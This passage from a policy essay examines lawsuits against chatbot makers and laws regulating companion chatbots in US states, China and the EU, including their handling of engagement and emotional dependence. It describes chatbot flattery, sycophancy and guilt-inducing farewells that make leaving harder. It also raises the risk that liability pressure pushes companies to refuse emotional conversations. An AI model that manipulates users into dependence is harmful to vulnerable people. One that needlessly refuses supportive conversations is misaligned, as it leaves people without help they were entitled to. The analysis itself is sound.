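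Courts and researchers ask different questions about causation. K.G.M. had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, not that social media harms the average user. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so evidence that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years would not necessarily clear OpenAI. A jury could find that ChatGPT made his condition worse, or that it made no difference. Either way, a verdict about one person is very weak evidence of how common such harm is.

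Companies also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is much weaker in a case about dependence, because OpenAI named dependence as a risk when it released GPT-4o. But companies then have a reason to study the danger less and publish fewer warnings, since each warning could help a future plaintiff prove that they knew about it.

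As a fallback, OpenAI argues in *Raine* that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. Holding the user responsible makes most sense for an adult who understood a product's risks and chose it anyway, but little sense for a child or for an adult who says the product made it harder to stop using it.

### What the statutes require

According to JCOTS, American states considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law. Most of the bills have similar rules on disclosure and crisis response. Chatbots must regularly tell users that they are not human, must refer suicidal users to help, and must not pose as licensed doctors. Operators must publish safety reports. The rules on engagement vary more.

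| Law or proposal | What it requires on engagement itself |
|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | No direct limit, though recurring reminders that the user is talking to an AI may interrupt a session |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Break reminders for minors every three hours |
| Typical state bills of 2026 | For minors, limits on unpredictable rewards and manipulative design |
| China's draft rules (2025) | Warnings against excessive use, intervention at signs of addiction, and assessment of users' emotional dependence |
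| The EU's AI Act (2024) | A ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |
| JCOTS's options for Virginia (2026) | Break reminders for everyone every two hours, usage summaries, easy exit, and a default model with limited sycophancy |

A reminder every three hours would affect very few people. Even on Character.AI, the highest reported average is about an hour and a half per day, so a typical user would never see one. The heaviest users, who may need the reminder most, would see it only after talking for three hours. Disclosure is also unlikely to reduce dependence much, because flattery and role-play work even on people who know they are talking to an AI.

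Many original supporters of California's companion chatbot law stopped backing it after legislators weakened it at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in such laws may end up covering mainstream chatbots too. New York can fine companies up to $15,000 a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025). A year of maximum fines would total about $5.5 million, which could ruin a small companion app but would be trivial for OpenAI.

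Congress has not passed a chatbot law. The House has approved the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions. A third, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers, which could replace stricter state rules with weaker federal ones.

China's draft deals with dependence most directly. It would also require companies to monitor users for it, which could mean analyzing very private conversations more closely. The data would be very useful to researchers, but many users would reasonably object to a company assessing their emotional state on a government's orders.

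The European ban covers manipulation that impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies when a company's techniques distort their behaviour, even if the company did not aim to do so. A separate provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. The requirement of significant harm is hard to meet for addictive design. A farewell that delays someone by 80 seconds is very unlikely to meet it, so a regulator would have to show what such farewells do to people over months. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could close some of this gap, because it is meant to deal with dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products generally.

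JCOTS's easy-exit proposal is probably the most useful rule in the table. It would prohibit manipulative features that make ending a chat or deleting an account harder than staying, which would cover guilt-inducing farewells and Character.AI's old deletion warning. Regulators could check compliance fairly cheaply by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit. The rule would also take almost nothing away from people who enjoy the product.

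### Whether liability would make companies change

Supporters of liability argue that a company will design its product more carefully if it has to pay for the harm. The company also knows its product better than any legislature does, so it may find safer designs that legislators would not think of. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors before any verdict in the lawsuits against it. OpenAI announced better crisis responses and plans for parental controls after the Raines sued, also before a verdict.

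Trials can also produce evidence that companies would not otherwise publish. In the states' case against Meta, jurors heard from current and former employees who had studied how teenagers used tools meant to curb problematic use. Similar testimony from employees of AI companies could show what the companies know about users who try and fail to cut down.

Liability deters a company only to the extent that injured people sue and win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000, or 1,000 people. If all 1,000 won $6 million each, the company would pay $6 billion, or $60 per user. If only one in 20 won, it would pay $3 per user, and it would keep a harmful feature that earned an extra $5 per user. Few people will sue over dependence that makes them lose sleep and friends but leads to no crisis, so lawsuits will put much less pressure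 on companies to prevent it.

Even very large payments may not be enough to make a company change its product's design. Meta's payments of $12.19 billion over ten years come to about $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2024 revenue. The limits on teenagers' use will probably change Instagram more than the payments will.

One objection is that the rules are too vague. JCOTS notes that laws use phrases such as "reasonable efforts" without a technical agency to explain them. For example, a limit on unpredictable rewards, read literally, could cover an ordinary homework helper, because nearly every chatbot reply is unpredictable. Such vagueness could lead careful companies to remove useful features and let careless ones argue in court for years about what the words mean.

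A more serious objection is that liability punishes companies for harm but doesn't reward them for helping people. A chatbot that comforts thousands of lonely people earns the company little more than their subscriptions, but one that mishandles a suicidal user may cost it millions. The company may find it safest to refuse emotional conversations, even with people who have nobody else to talk to. Courts can reduce this danger by asking whether a safer design would have kept most of the benefits, which is one reason the requirement of a reasonable alternative is valuable.

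JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it still recommends legislation, partly because voluntary commitments by social media companies mostly failed. It also recommends that companies report harmful incidents and that the state review the data after a year. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty if legislators are willing to repeal rules that don't work. The case for acting early is strongest for rules such as requiring an easy exit, which would do little damage if the critics are wrong about addiction. It is much weaker for a general ban on warm or emotional replies, which would restrict more speech and could take support away from people who need it.
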